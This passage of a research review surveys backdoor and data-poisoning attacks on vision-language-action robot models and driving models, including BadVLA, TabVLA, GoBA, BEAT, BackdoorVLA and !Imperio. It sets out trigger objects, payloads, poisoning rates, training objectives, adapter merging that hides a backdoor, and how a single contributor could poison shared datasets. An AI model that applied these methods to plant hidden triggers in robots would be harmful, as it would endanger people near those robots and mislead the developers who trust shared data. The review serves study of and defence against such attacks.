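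The advantage over BadVLA is large on LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Spatial. On LIBERO-Object the methods score about the same, and BadVLA scores slightly higher with background triggers. An and colleagues suggest that a vision model learns to treat upturned and upright cups as much the same, so BadVLA can't push their features apart. That is plausible for cups, but it doesn't explain the low scores with a potted plant, which is either present or absent, or why the same method did much better on the other two suites.

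In stage one, their version of BadVLA only separates clean and triggered features, and omits the important reference term that holds the clean ones in place. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, removing that term did the most damage to clean success on LIBERO-10. The rebuilt version shows the same weakness, completing 70% to 75% of clean LIBERO-10 tasks against 85.2% for the untampered π0. A complete version might have been a stronger competitor.

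### What FlowHijack's scores count

An and colleagues criticise BadVLA for causing only unspecified failure. FlowHijack lets the attacker choose a pose or offset, but its attack success rate counts any failed task, whether or not the arm reached the chosen pose or missed by the chosen distance. FlowHijack's scores, like BadVLA's, are therefore evidence only that the trigger stops the robot from completing its task.

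The definition doesn't fit all the results either. An and colleagues reported an ASR of exactly 0% in all four suites after removing the hijacking term. The resulting model completed only 84.4% of LIBERO-10 tasks without the trigger, so some triggered tasks would surely have failed too, and counting every failure would have given an ASR of around 16%. They may have counted only tasks that the model normally completes, or subtracted ordinary failures. A smaller mismatch appears on LIBERO-Spatial, where the offset attack with the object-state trigger scores 91.1% in the main results and 100% in the test of its components.

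The evidence that the backdoor responds to the cup's state is more straightforward. On LIBERO-Goal, an upside-down cup produced an ASR of at least 95% in three positions and at sizes from half to twice the usual. A cup that was upright or on its side produced an ASR of about 10%. A household could therefore use the cup every day for months before someone set off the backdoor by putting the cup upside down to dry.

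The speed-matching term had little effect on the ASR, which changed by at most 2.3 points when the term was removed. In a trial of putting a bowl on a plate, the arm's speed jumped to more than three times the normal peak without the term, but stayed close to the normal curve with it. The paper labels the normal peak as 6 to 7 metres per second, which is far too fast for a tabletop arm, so only the ratio is informative. This test does not fully support the claim that nobody could tell the malicious movements from normal ones, because it covers only speed on one task. A person in the room would still see the gripper close without grasping anything.

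An and colleagues also installed backdoors in a real Franka arm, a common research robot, and tested it on five desk tasks and five kitchen tasks. In one case, a white bag in the background made the gripper stop short of an ink bottle. In the other, a lid on a cup made the gripper miss the rim of a bowl it was supposed to lift. They report that the robot failed consistently when a trigger was present, but give no success rates or trial counts for the arm.

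## Everyday objects that switch a robot to another task, 2025 to 2026

BadVLA used a red mug as a trigger to make the robot fail at its task, and FlowHijack used an upturned cup in the same way. It is harder to make the arm do something specific when the object appears, such as carry the cup to the bin. Researchers published four attacks with this aim in October and November 2025. Their payloads range from opening the gripper to carrying out a whole task the user never asked for.

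### What makes an object a difficult trigger

A patch that the attacker draws into the camera image has the same appearance and position in every frame, but a physical object's appearance keeps changing. In a 224-pixel image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a mug 10 cm wide is about 39 pixels wide from half a metre away and 10 pixels wide from two metres. Its colours change with the light, its handle disappears when someone turns it, and the robot's arm may pass in front of it. If the camera is on the arm's wrist, the mug also moves across the image whenever the arm moves. TrojanRobot's small model had trouble with one such change, a CD seen at an angle.

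A backdoored model has to treat all these views as the same cue, often after only a few poisoned recordings, and ignore other mugs. This is easier in LIBERO than in a real kitchen because LIBERO's main camera doesn't move. A simulated object that always starts in roughly the same spot is more like a patch than a real mug left on a counter.

An untargeted attack only has to make the robot fail, but for a targeted attack to work, the model must learn from the poisoned recordings both when to abandon the user's task and how to carry out the attacker's. In several of the experiments below, the model learnt when to switch but often performed the new task badly.

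### TabVLA opens the gripper

The simplest payload changes one of the seven numbers in a movement. *TabVLA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) aims to make an arm open its gripper as soon as a trigger appears, so that it drops whatever it is holding. The attack was renamed DropVLA in a later revision.

The attacker can alter a small share of the recordings that someone else will use for fine-tuning, but has no access to the model. In the poisoned recordings, the trigger is present while the gripper is closed, and the attacker changes the gripper command to "open" but leaves the arm's other movements as they were. Xu and colleagues attacked a successor to OpenVLA that predicts several steps at once, so they had to change whole stretches of a recording. When they changed only isolated steps, the model received contradictory examples and didn't learn the backdoor properly.

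They tested the attack on LIBERO-Spatial, switching the trigger on when the arm had lifted an object 9 cm off the table. An attack counts as successful if the gripper opens within 0.05 seconds of simulated time. The simulation pauses while the model computes, so a real arm would react more slowly. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for three poisoning rates, averaged over three training runs.

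| Trigger | 5% poisoned | 1.25% poisoned | 0.31% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red dot in the image | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| Word in the instruction | 100 | 66.7 | 31.2 |
| Both | 100 | 99.7 | 98.2 |

The lowest rate, 0.31%, amounts to one or two of the suite's 500 recordings, and clean success stayed above 95% throughout. Results for the word were all-or-nothing, which the averages don't show. The reported spread is more than 50 percentage points at the two lower rates, which fits two of three runs working at 1.25% and only one at 0.31%.

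The trigger in these tests is a dot drawn in the top left corner of the image, not an object. Xu and colleagues could change its shape, double its size or make it faint without affecting the ASR. For the model trained on the dot alone, moving the dot to the centre cut the ASR from 99.5% to 0.5%, while moving it to the bottom right corner cut it to 85.5%. The model had evidently learnt to react to a mark near the edge of the image, and a real object can't be relied on to stay there.

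Xu and colleagues then tried a real blue cube with a Franka arm running π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs tokens. They poisoned 4% of the recordings and put the cube where it had stood during training. The attack worked in 20% of 200 trials. They attribute the low success rate to the cube's position in the image, which changed as the robot and the viewpoint moved, even though the cube stayed still. The tests with the dot support this explanation. They don't report how often the arm dropped things when the cube was absent, so some of the 20% may be accidental drops.

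Li and colleagues report the same figure in *AttackVLA*, for the same arm, model, trigger and number of trials. The two papers share several authors, so both figures probably come from one experiment, not a replication.

Opening the gripper is useful to an attacker because almost every task involves holding something. Xu and colleagues trained backdoored models on LIBERO-Spatial and ran them on LIBERO-Goal without further training. The dot made the arm let go in 96% of the 134 runs in which the arm lifted an object. The word alone worked in fewer than 1% of runs.

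### GoBA gives the robot another goal

In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built BadVLA, present GoBA, an attack designed to make the robot complete a different task. The trigger is a box with a toxic-substance label. When the box is on the table, the arm should ignore its instruction, pick up the box and put it on the right-hand side of the table.

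The attacker adds recordings to a public dataset and doesn't need to know anything about the models that will train on it. Zhou and colleagues published their recordings as BadLIBERO, with 12 for each of the 40 LIBERO tasks. Human operators steered the simulated arm, as they had for the original benchmark. The instruction might ask for the alphabet soup to go in the basket, but the operator moves the box instead. The images and movements are unaltered, and the recording looks odd only to someone who compares it with the instruction. The main tests used a poisoning rate of 10%, or about five such recordings per task alongside 50 clean ones.

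GoBA's success casts doubt on earlier claims that ordinary poisoning doesn't work on VLAs. In *BadVLA*'s tests, a data-poisoning baseline completed no tasks, with or without the trigger, and Chen and colleagues blamed conflicting gradients for such failures. Those baselines may have been faulty, or poisoned recordings may do little damage when each movement still fits the picture, as in GoBA, but a lot when the attacker attaches arbitrary movements to them.

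### Nothing, a try or a success

Zhou and colleagues sorted the triggered runs into three levels. At level 1, the arm touches nothing. At level 2, it touches the box but fails to pick it up or to put it in the right place. At level 3, it completes the attacker's task. The few remaining runs include those where the arm did what the user asked. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Suite | OpenVLA, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | OpenVLA clean success, before → after | π0, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | π0 clean success, before → after |
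|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 5.9 / 33.0 / 59.6 | 53.7 → 58.9 | 0 / 2.1 / 97.9 | 85.2 → 87.3 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 2.4 / 40.6 / 53.0 | 79.2 → 80.5 | 0 / 3.0 / 97.0 | 95.8 → 95.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | 0.7 / 35.3 / 63.1 | 88.4 → 92.9 | 0 / 1.9 / 98.1 | 98.8 → 99.1 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 1.1 / 39.7 / 57.9 | 84.7 → 86.0 | 0 / 4.8 / 95.1 | 96.8 → 97.5 |

On average, π0 completed the attacker's task in 97.0% of runs and OpenVLA in 58.4%. OpenVLA reached the box but fumbled it in another 37%, so it reached the box in about 96% of runs. The backdoor therefore switched the goal almost as reliably in OpenVLA as in π0, and most of the gap in completion comes from how well each model handles the box. This assumes, as Zhou and colleagues do, that contact with the box means the arm was attempting the attacker's task. They report no runs of an untampered arm with the box in its way, so the rate of accidental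 contact is unknown.

Unlike the graded measure, BadVLA's untargeted score gives full credit for any failure of the user's task, so it doesn't show whether the robot did the attacker's task instead. By this score, the same OpenVLA runs have an average ASR of 99.6%.

The paper's abstract reports 97.0% success with no loss of clean performance, but this result is for π0 only. OpenVLA's clean "before" scores average 76.5%, exactly the published figure for the original model, so Zhou and colleagues probably took them from earlier work. If so, the apparent gain of 5 points on LIBERO-10 reflects differences between two laboratories' training runs, and such differences could also hide a small loss from the poisoning.

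All of GoBA's tests were in simulation. Another team ran three attacks with the same instruction, to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket, in *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors at run time. Under BadVLA, the robot moved away from both items. Under DropVLA, it approached one of them and opened its gripper. Under GoBA, it picked up the toxic box and carried it off. These are single illustrated runs, so they confirm the kind of behaviour but not how often it occurs.

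The three levels don't measure damage either. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reused the box and separately counted dropped objects, lost grips and things the arm pushed or tilted, including in runs where the robot achieved the attacker's goal.

### Which objects worked best

Zhou and colleagues tried variations on OpenVLA in the LIBERO-Object suite, using a packet of cookies as a new trigger. The success rates below are for level 3.

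Success depended somewhat on the attacker's choice of task. The arm succeeded in 62.3% of runs when the task was to move the packet to a new place, 60.1% when it was to put the packet in the usual basket, and 49.3% when it was to take the user's own object to the new place. In 29.6% of runs with that last task, the arm touched nothing.

The colour of the packet seemed to make more difference. Success was 62.3% with the original packaging, 66.7% with black, 73.1% with random coloured noise and 77.3% with white. Zhou and colleagues give error margins of at most 3 points, which they calculated by repeating the evaluation three times. These margins don't cover variation between training runs, so the ranking of the colours is uncertain.

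The packet's size appeared to matter very little. Zhou and colleagues varied its volume from 0.1% to 337.5% of the original, or from a tenth of its width to one and a half times, and the success rate stayed between 47.7% and 54.9%. The arm didn't have to pick up the packet in this test, so a tiny one was no harder to handle. The researchers count the 52.0% for the smallest packet as a successful attack, although they had called the 49.3% for the same task with a normal packet unsuccessful, and they don't state the threshold.

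The attacker can train the backdoor with a packet of almost any size but must then use that size, because a backdoor trained with one size generally failed with the others. The only exception was the model trained on the largest packet, which also reacted to the normal-sized one. A packet half as wide looks much like the same packet at twice the distance, so this backdoor might stop working if the owner moved the camera. The original and noisy packaging were interchangeable as triggers, but the plain colours were not. Such a narrow trigger is less likely to be activated by accident, but it requires the attacker to bring the right packet.

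Objects that are hard to grasp made poor triggers when the arm had to pick them up. With a knife, the arm succeeded in only 25.6% of runs and touched the knife without completing the task in another 59.0%. A robot that fumbles a knife may be no safer than one that carries it properly.

Extra copies of the trigger also reduced success, from 62.3% with one packet to 55.0% with two and 27.2% with three. In some runs the arm swung back and forth between packets, and in others it picked up the right one and then froze. Zhou and colleagues suggest that another packet near the original spot made it look as though the arm hadn't picked anything up yet. This is plausible, since OpenVLA has no memory of earlier steps.

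They also lowered the poisoning rate. At a rate of 10%, success was 84.9%, far above OpenVLA's scores in the main tests, so these results are useful only for showing how success falls with the poisoning rate. At 2%, or one poisoned recording per task, success was 66.5%. At 1%, only half of the tasks had a poisoned recording, and success averaged 22.9%. Zhou and colleagues found that the trigger worked almost only on those tasks, which implies a success rate of about 46% on them. The model had learned to associate the box with particular instructions and scenes. TabVLA's gripper command did carry over to a different suite, but its trigger was a fixed dot.

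### Objects that mislead driving models

Researchers had used objects as triggers in driving more than a year earlier. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents BadVLMDriver, an attack on models that generate driving advice from road scenes. The trigger is a red balloon, a football, a traffic cone, a rose or a fire hydrant, and the payload is advice to accelerate or brake suddenly. The attacker supplies the model and fully controls its training.

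Photographing balloons on many roads would be slow, so Ni and colleagues used an image-editing model to add balloons to existing pictures and a language model to rewrite the driving advice. They trained the driving model on each altered picture together with the original, which kept its normal, safe answer. This pairing was meant to sharpen the contrast between scenes with and without a balloon, so that the attacker would need fewer examples.

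The model advised sudden acceleration in 92% of cases where a pedestrian was holding a red balloon. On real-world pictures without the trigger, the false activation rate was 0.3%. At that rate, a car that queried the model once a second would receive this advice about 11 times an hour if the errors were spread evenly, which is often enough for a driver to notice.

The model also only writes advice about single pictures. A separate planner would have to turn that advice into motion, so the result is weak evidence of what the whole car would do. The evidence is stronger for the trigger than for the payload, because the model can recognise a balloon in varied street scenes. The later *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections instead of objects as triggers.

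### BEAT trains on pairs of scenes

False activation is a bigger problem for a household robot that walks around, because it sees each object from many sides and passes thousands of things that aren't the trigger. Zhan, Ha and colleagues developed *BEAT* to deal with this and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

BEAT targets a vision-language model used as a planner. At each step, the model receives the user's instruction, a record of earlier actions and the current camera image, and picks the next action from a list. Each action covers much more than one of OpenVLA's. Picking up a vase, for example, can be a single action, with the simulator controlling the joints. The attacker fine-tunes the model and publishes it as an improved version, as in BALD.

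Zhan and colleagues used two simulated environments. In OmniGibson, the trigger was a kitchen knife and the payload was to put the knife on the sofa. In ALFRED, the trigger was a vase and the payload was to pick it up and drop it on the floor. Successful attacks took nine steps on average after the object came into view.

The poisoned data came from runs in which an ordinary model carried out the user's task until the trigger object appeared, when a simple program took over and performed the attack. Fine-tuning on a mix of these and ordinary runs gave poor results. In ALFRED, one model behaved as though it had seen the trigger object, a vase, in 81.3% of scenes without one.

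The likely reason is that the two kinds of run differ in more than the object. Every attack example comes from the middle of a task, in one of the scenes chosen for the attack, so a model could use the room, the furniture or the earlier actions as its cue. To remove these other cues, Zhan and colleagues replayed the same actions in the same scene without the knife, which produced pairs of images that had identical histories and differed only in the knife.

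A second stage of training then uses preference learning, in which the model learns which of two answers is better. For each image, it minimises

−log σ(β log[π(a_w) / π_ref(a_w)] − β log[π(a_l) / π_ref(a_l)]).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an action, π_ref is the probability from the model after the first stage, a_w is the preferred action and a_l is the other one. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the model should separate the two actions. The attacker's action is preferred when the knife is in the image, and the ordinary action is preferred otherwise. An additional term keeps the preferred action likely, so that the model can still do its job.

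The formula shows why the pairs suppress false activation. At the start, both ratios are 1, so the penalty is −log 0.5, or 0.69, for each image and 1.39 for the pair. If the model becomes more likely to attack in both images equally, the penalty falls for the image with the knife but rises at least as much for the one without, so the total can't drop below 1.39. The model can reduce the total only by treating the two images differently, and they differ only in the knife.

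The table gives the results in per cent. "Imitation" means the first stage only, and "pairs" means both stages. A false activation is a run without the trigger in which the model's written reasoning refers to it.

| Model and training | OmniGibson, clean success / ASR / false activations | ALFRED, clean success / ASR / false activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, imitation | 10 / 47.6 / 7.0 | 17 / 40.2 / 22.5 |
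| Qwen2-VL, pairs | 18 / 77.9 / 0 | 34 / 59.2 / 0 |
| InternVL3, imitation | 11 / 46.5 / 50.0 | 16 / 69.0 / 81.3 |
| InternVL3, pairs | 23 / 74.1 / 0 | 26 / 80.8 / 0 |
| GPT-4o, imitation | 23 / 32.4 / 10.0 | 14 / 55.8 / 19.5 |

Training on the pairs removed the false activations and raised the ASR in every comparison. It also restored clean success to slightly above the 17% to 32% achieved by models fine-tuned on clean data alone. Zhan and colleagues couldn't apply the second stage to GPT-4o because OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't support preference training with images. With about 100 test scenarios for each environment, a measured false-activation rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

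Zhan and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL only on the pairs, skipping the first stage, which uses demonstrations. This model recognised the moment to switch almost perfectly, but its ASR in OmniGibson fell from 77.9% to between 58.1% and 67.6%, and it completed only 3% to 4% of ordinary tasks. The model therefore learns when to attack from the pairs but needs the demonstrations to learn how to carry out the attack.

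Even the best of these backdoored planners completed only about a third of clean tasks, and Qwen2-VL put the knife on the sofa four times as often as it completed a clean task in the same environment. The attacker's task is easier than the varied clean tasks because it is the same every time and the training data contains many examples of it. A user would have little reason to keep a robot that failed so often, so the experiments don't establish whether a backdoor would stay hidden in one that worked.

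When Zhan and colleagues put the knife in places where it had never been during training, such as a bathroom, a garden and a supermarket, it activated the backdoor 92.3% of the time across 27 tasks. That figure measures how often the robot switched tasks, whether or not it completed the new plan. When attacks failed in ALFRED, it was usually because the vase was small or partly hidden, or because the robot had to put something else down first. In OmniGibson, the robot often switched correctly and then failed to navigate or grasp.

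As with BALD, the model's written reasoning gives the backdoor away, here by referring to an invented rule about knives.

### BackdoorVLA demands a full sequence of movements

BEAT's planner leaves the individual movements to the simulator, but a VLA has to produce them itself. Li and colleagues tested this harder case in *AttackVLA* with their own method, BackdoorVLA. The trigger combines an object on the table (a popcorn container in simulation) with an odd word, "magic", in the instruction. For each task, the researchers picked another task at random from the same suite and used its action sequence as the payload.

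The attack poisons 4% of the recordings, or about two of the 50 for each task. Li and colleagues chose how long to train each model, because targeted success rose at first and then declined with further training. An attacker who only contributes data couldn't make that choice, so the results reflect a favourable stopping point.

A trial counts as a success only if the robot reproduces the whole sequence. The table gives the targeted ASR in per cent. For comparison, the last row shows BadVLA's average untargeted ASR with a red mug, which Li and colleagues measured on the same models and suites.

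| Suite | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 100 | 87.8 | 56.7 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.0 | 53.3 | 82.2 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 92.2 | 44.4 | 10.0 |
| LIBERO-10 | 19.2 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Average, BackdoorVLA | 75.4 | 51.6 | 48.2 |
| Average, BadVLA with mug | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.7 |

BackdoorVLA averages 58.4% overall, the same as GoBA's level 3 average on OpenVLA. BackdoorVLA's scores range from 10% to 100% with the same method and poisoning rate, so an attacker who wanted a particular action couldn't predict from one model or suite how well the attack would work on another. BadVLA's scores hardly vary between models, because any task failure counts as a successful attack.

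The low scores don't all have the same cause. SpatialVLA completed only 19% of clean LIBERO-10 tasks, so its targeted score of 21% probably reflects the model's limited skill. OpenVLA could evidently handle long tasks, since it completed 76.6% of the clean ones in that suite, but it completed only 19.2% of the attacker's. Li and colleagues think that about two poisoned recordings per task were too few for such varied tasks. Their results at a higher rate support this for OpenVLA, whose targeted score on LIBERO-10 rose to 49.4% when they poisoned 10% of the recordings. But π0-fast stayed at 3.3% on LIBERO-Goal at both rates, although it completed 74% of clean tasks there.

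Some of these numbers also vary between experiments. In the test of poisoning rates, π0-fast averages 43.2% at a rate of 4%, but it averages 48.2% in the main results for what seems to be the same setting. On LIBERO-Object alone, the scores are 43.3% and 56.7%. Smaller differences between suites or models may therefore not be meaningful.

GoBA scored 97.0% on π0, against 48.2% for BackdoorVLA on π0-fast, but its task was easier. Its payload was the same in every scene, so about 50 recordings per suite taught a single task. BackdoorVLA apparently had to teach ten different substitutions with about two recordings each. GoBA also used a higher poisoning rate, and Zhou and colleagues judged it by where the box ended up, not by whether the arm followed a set sequence.

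BackdoorVLA's targets also had an advantage, because the clean recordings already taught the robot to perform them. Targets taken from the same benchmark don't test Li and colleagues' argument that a backdoor can teach a robot an action beyond its original abilities.

### The word does much of the work

Li and colleagues also trained models with only one part of the trigger. The averages over all three VLAs were 66.7% for the word alone, 46.2% for the object alone and 58.4% for both together. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA scored 100% with the word and 5.3% with the object. This fits the difficulties described at the start of the section, because the word is identical at every step, while the object can look different or be hidden by the arm.

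However, the word "magic" is a weakness in the threat model because no user would write it in an instruction to a robot. The attacker has to insert it while the robot is running, as in BALD's word injection. The relevant score for an attacker who can only put an object on the table is 46.2%.

Requiring two cues could at least prevent accidental activation, if the model waits for both. Li and colleagues don't report what the combined version does when it sees only one. Xu and colleagues tested this with TabVLA and found that the model trained on the dot and the word together had learnt to use the dot and ignore the word. It still opened the gripper in nearly all runs when they left out the word, but in 1% when they left out the dot.

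Li and colleagues' last experiment used a real Franka arm running π0-fast, with a blue cube and the word as triggers. The user's task was to put a blue cup on a plate. They trained one backdoored model to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin and another to put it on the plate. The arm carried out the attacker's sequence in 50% of trials on average, and the clean success rate was 60%. They give no score for a model without the backdoor, so the backdoor's effect on normal performance is unknown.

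TabVLA reached only 20% on the same arm, even though opening the gripper is far simpler than moving food to a bin. Its only trigger was the cube, while BackdoorVLA also used the word. The word may explain most of the difference, because it doesn't depend on the camera. Li and colleagues could check this by repeating the trials with the cube alone.

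## Fewer poisoned demonstrations and less visible deviations, 2025 to 2026

GoBA and BackdoorVLA redirected robot arms through ordinary data poisoning. Altered recordings made up 10% of the training data for GoBA and 4% for BackdoorVLA. In the tests for *BadVLA*, however, ordinary poisoning left the model unable to complete any task, even without the trigger.

### Random actions and coherent ones

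One possible explanation, raised in the previous section, is that training on arbitrary movements damages a model's skill, while training on coherent demonstrations like GoBA's doesn't. This fits BadVLA's baseline, which paired its trigger with random movements, so two nearly identical frames could be labelled with opposite commands.

Coherent demonstrations do seem fairly harmless. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang and colleagues repeated GoBA and BackdoorVLA on four VLAs with only 1% of the recordings poisoned. Clean success averaged 8.7 and 9.6 percentage points, respectively, below the published scores of unpoisoned models, and some of that loss may not come from the poison. On OpenVLA-OFT, the successor to OpenVLA with continuous outputs, the repeated attacks apparently received less than a third of the training updates given to the team's own method.

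But poisoning with incoherent actions does not always harm clean performance. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) paired a trigger word with one fixed pose unrelated to the scene, and the robot's success without the word stayed at about 50%. In *ATAAT*, Chen and colleagues also used a chosen action instead of random ones for their simple poisoning baseline, but clean success fell to 4.5%.

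Random commands shouldn't destroy a model by themselves either. Suppose a model can't detect the trigger, half of its training frames have random commands, and the other half always have the right command for a given picture. With OpenVLA's 256 bins, the model would still give the right bin a probability of about 50% and each wrong bin about 0.2%, so a robot that picks the most likely bin would move correctly. OpenVLA-OFT minimises absolute error, so its best prediction is the median, which stays correct as long as the right command has a majority. Kiourti and colleagues' Atari agents learnt to act at random when a patch appeared and still played normally without it.

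A fault in the training set-up or a very high poisoning rate would therefore better explain a score of exactly zero. BadVLA doesn't give the rate. Its second baseline pushed the model towards the command furthest from the correct one and also scored zero everywhere, which suggests that both results have the same cause. None of these teams ran the comparison needed to settle the matter, which is to train three models with the same recordings, trigger and rate, and vary only whether the commands are random, fixed or coherent.

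### One bad recording, then three

Bühler and Schutera tested how few poisoned demonstrations are enough to implant a backdoor. They used SmolVLA, a small open VLA for cheap hardware, on a low-cost SO-101 arm that had to put a blue Lego brick on a black square within 30 seconds. They trained it on 320 clean demonstrations. They made the poisoned ones by editing copies of clean demonstrations, which an attacker can do without a robot. In each copy, they repeated the first camera frame for the whole 15 seconds, put "!Imperio" in front of the instruction and replaced every action with the same joint position.

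The table gives the success rate at the user's task in per cent.

| Poisoned demonstrations added | Without the trigger word | With the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50 | 27.8 |
| 1 | about 50 | 6.7 |
| 3 | about 50 | 0 |

In the first row's control, the odd word alone nearly halved the success rate of a robot without a backdoor. The damage from one poisoned demonstration is therefore the fall from 27.8% to 6.7% (from 25 successes to 6 in 90 runs), not the fall from 50%.

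With one poisoned demonstration, the model did not learn the payload. Its predicted joint angles for held-out recordings stayed as close to the recorded ones as before, so the arm still moved plausibly, but it no longer finished the task reliably. With three poisoned demonstrations, a poisoning rate of 0.9%, the arm went to the fixed pose and stayed there. This happened wherever the trigger word appeared in the instruction, although the poisoned data only had it at the front.

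Bühler and Schutera trained one model for each row, so chance variation between training runs could explain part of the fall in the second row. In the TabVLA tests, a trigger word at a similar rate apparently worked in only one of three training runs. Chance is a poor explanation for the third row, because the arm adopted the attacker's pose.

This backdoor is easier to find in the data than in the robot. Anyone who played one of the three poisoned demonstrations would see a still picture for 15 seconds, and a search for recordings without movement would find all three. The attacker also has to get a strange word into the instruction while the robot is working, as with BackdoorVLA's trigger word "magic".

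### Five recordings and a redesigned cup

An attack that makes an arm carry out a whole task must teach it many correct steps, whereas one that stops the arm needs only a single pose. When Huang and colleagues repeated the GoBA and BackdoorVLA attacks at a poisoning rate of 1%, the arm completed the attacker's task in fewer than 18% of runs on average, whichever model they used. It nearly always approached the trigger object, so it had learnt when to switch tasks, but it usually failed to finish. With GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT, about half of all runs in LIBERO-Spatial failed between lifting the object and letting go of it.

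Huang and colleagues' own attack is more effective with the same amount of poisoned data. In LIBERO-Spatial, the trigger is a cup and the payload is to put it on a plate. They first freeze the model and adjust the cup's surface pattern, size and position in the rendered images. These adjustments shift the model's attention from the object named in the instruction to the cup, and bring the model's output closer to the actions the attacker wants.

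Next, they train two LoRA adapters, which sit one after the other in each layer:

z = (I + T)((W + C)x + b).

x is the input to the layer, z is its output, and W and b are the original weights. Clean demonstrations update only C and poisoned ones update only T, so the many clean examples can't overwrite what the model learned from the few poisoned ones. A further step corrects updates to T that would harm ordinary tasks. Together with a final recalibration, this cut the share of training steps in which clean and poisoned gradients conflicted from 68% to 38%. The attacker then multiplies everything into a single set of weights, which leaves no separate adapter for a buyer to find.

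The table gives percentages averaged over the four LIBERO suites, at a poisoning rate of 1%. Target success means that the arm completed the attacker's task and the object then lay still.

| Model | Clean success, unpoisoned → attacked | Target success | Target success, best repeated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 → 72.2 | 75.3 | 10.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 → 93.2 | 79.0 | 17.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 → 91.1 | 78.3 | 17.9 |
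| π0.5 | 96.9 → 93.2 | 80.3 | 16.6 |

Huang and colleagues used five poisoned recordings from five of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, but tested the backdoor on all ten. This is a clear advance on GoBA, whose trigger, at the same poisoning rate, worked almost only on tasks with a poisoned recording.

Most of the gain comes from redesigning the cup. With the same training method, target success in LIBERO-Spatial was 20.4% with an ordinary cup and 86.4% with the redesigned one. Success was still 68.8% with the redesigned cup and a single adapter for all the data.

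The 1% in the paper's title refers to the data, but the attacker also controls the training, so someone who only donates recordings can't use the two adapters. A donor could still use a public model to redesign a cup and then film it. The single-adapter version's 68.8% is a rough and probably generous estimate of what a donor might achieve, since that version started from a model that already had extensive clean training.

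Huang and colleagues also used a real arm running π0.5, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. The arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 runs with the trigger. Without the trigger, it completed the user's task in 48 of 80 runs, compared with 50 of 80 for an arm without a backdoor. The attacker's task was easier than some of the user's. On a two-step job with an apple and a bowl, the arm completed the attacker's task in 70% of runs and the user's in 30%. The physical trigger is described only as a blue cup, so it is unclear whether the redesign helped outside simulation.

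### Poison with the correct actions

All of these attacks change what the robot does in the poisoned recordings, so a careful reviewer could notice that the arm ignores its instruction. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by leaving the actions unchanged. The attacker picks frames in which the demonstrator already took the action the attacker wants, and adds the trigger to those images.

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested this in a simulated car-racing game with five actions, one of which is to accelerate. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to imitate recorded actions, which is also how most VLAs learn. They put a red square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of 5% of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerated, or 2.31% of all frames. Accelerating was the right action in all of these frames, but because the square appeared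 nowhere else, it perfectly predicted acceleration in the training data.

After training, the backdoored model chose to accelerate in 96.5% of frames with the trigger square, compared with 30.8% for a model without a backdoor. Without the trigger, the backdoored model's average game score was 839, compared with 841 for the model without a backdoor. A square of random noise, which is harder to spot, worked in 80.4% of frames.

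Game scores held up until the attacker had marked more than about 70% of the accelerating frames, and collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A simpler explanation may be that at 100%, the training data contains no frames in which the car accelerates without the square, so the model doesn't learn to accelerate on a clean screen.

The method can only trigger an action that the data already contain, and these tests covered a single action in a game. It seems unlikely to produce a long detour to the rubbish bin. Opening a gripper would suit it better, because nearly every demonstration of moving an object ends with that action. An attacker could make sure that a certain object was in view whenever the gripper opened. The unedited recordings would show real objects and correct movements. Kalra and colleagues did not try the attack on a robot arm.

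### From one contributor to many robots

Poisoned data can spread widely through shared datasets and models. A contributor uploads a dataset, a developer pools it with many others to train a general model, and users download the model and fine-tune it for their own robots. The users never deal with the contributor and may not know that the dataset exists. A backdoor reaches their robots if it survives both dilution by the other datasets and fine-tuning.

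Bühler and Schutera estimate how much poisoned data would be diluted in LeRobot, an open robotics platform whose community collection held 481 datasets with 22,900 episodes. To poison 1% of the episodes, an attacker would have to contribute about 230, the equivalent of roughly five average datasets of about 48 episodes each. The average dataset makes up 1.4% of a pool of 70 large laboratory datasets, about the number in Open X-Embodiment, so one dishonest contributor could reach 1% alone.

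These estimates assume that an attack's success depends on the share of data that is poisoned. Bühler and Schutera also cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 poisoned samples are enough to backdoor language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If robot models followed the same pattern, a fixed number of poisoned episodes might be enough in a pool of any size. GoBA's results suggest otherwise, because a trigger that works only on tasks with poisoned recordings would require poisoned recordings across much of a varied pool. It remains unclear which pattern holds, because the experiments all poisoned a small dataset for one robot or benchmark, and none trained a general model on a poisoned pool.

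Researchers built every backdoor in these papers, and none of the papers documents a real attack. Bühler and Schutera project that poisoned data could reach robots through shared datasets, but their nearest example from outside the laboratory is a chatbot, Grok, whose safeguards people tried to weaken by planting text across the internet. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because a robot's owner has nothing to report until someone triggers the backdoor.

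### A pose as the trigger

A trigger word or a box with a toxic-substance label may draw attention when the attacker uses it. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's pose as the trigger instead, so nothing unusual has to appear on the table or in the instruction.

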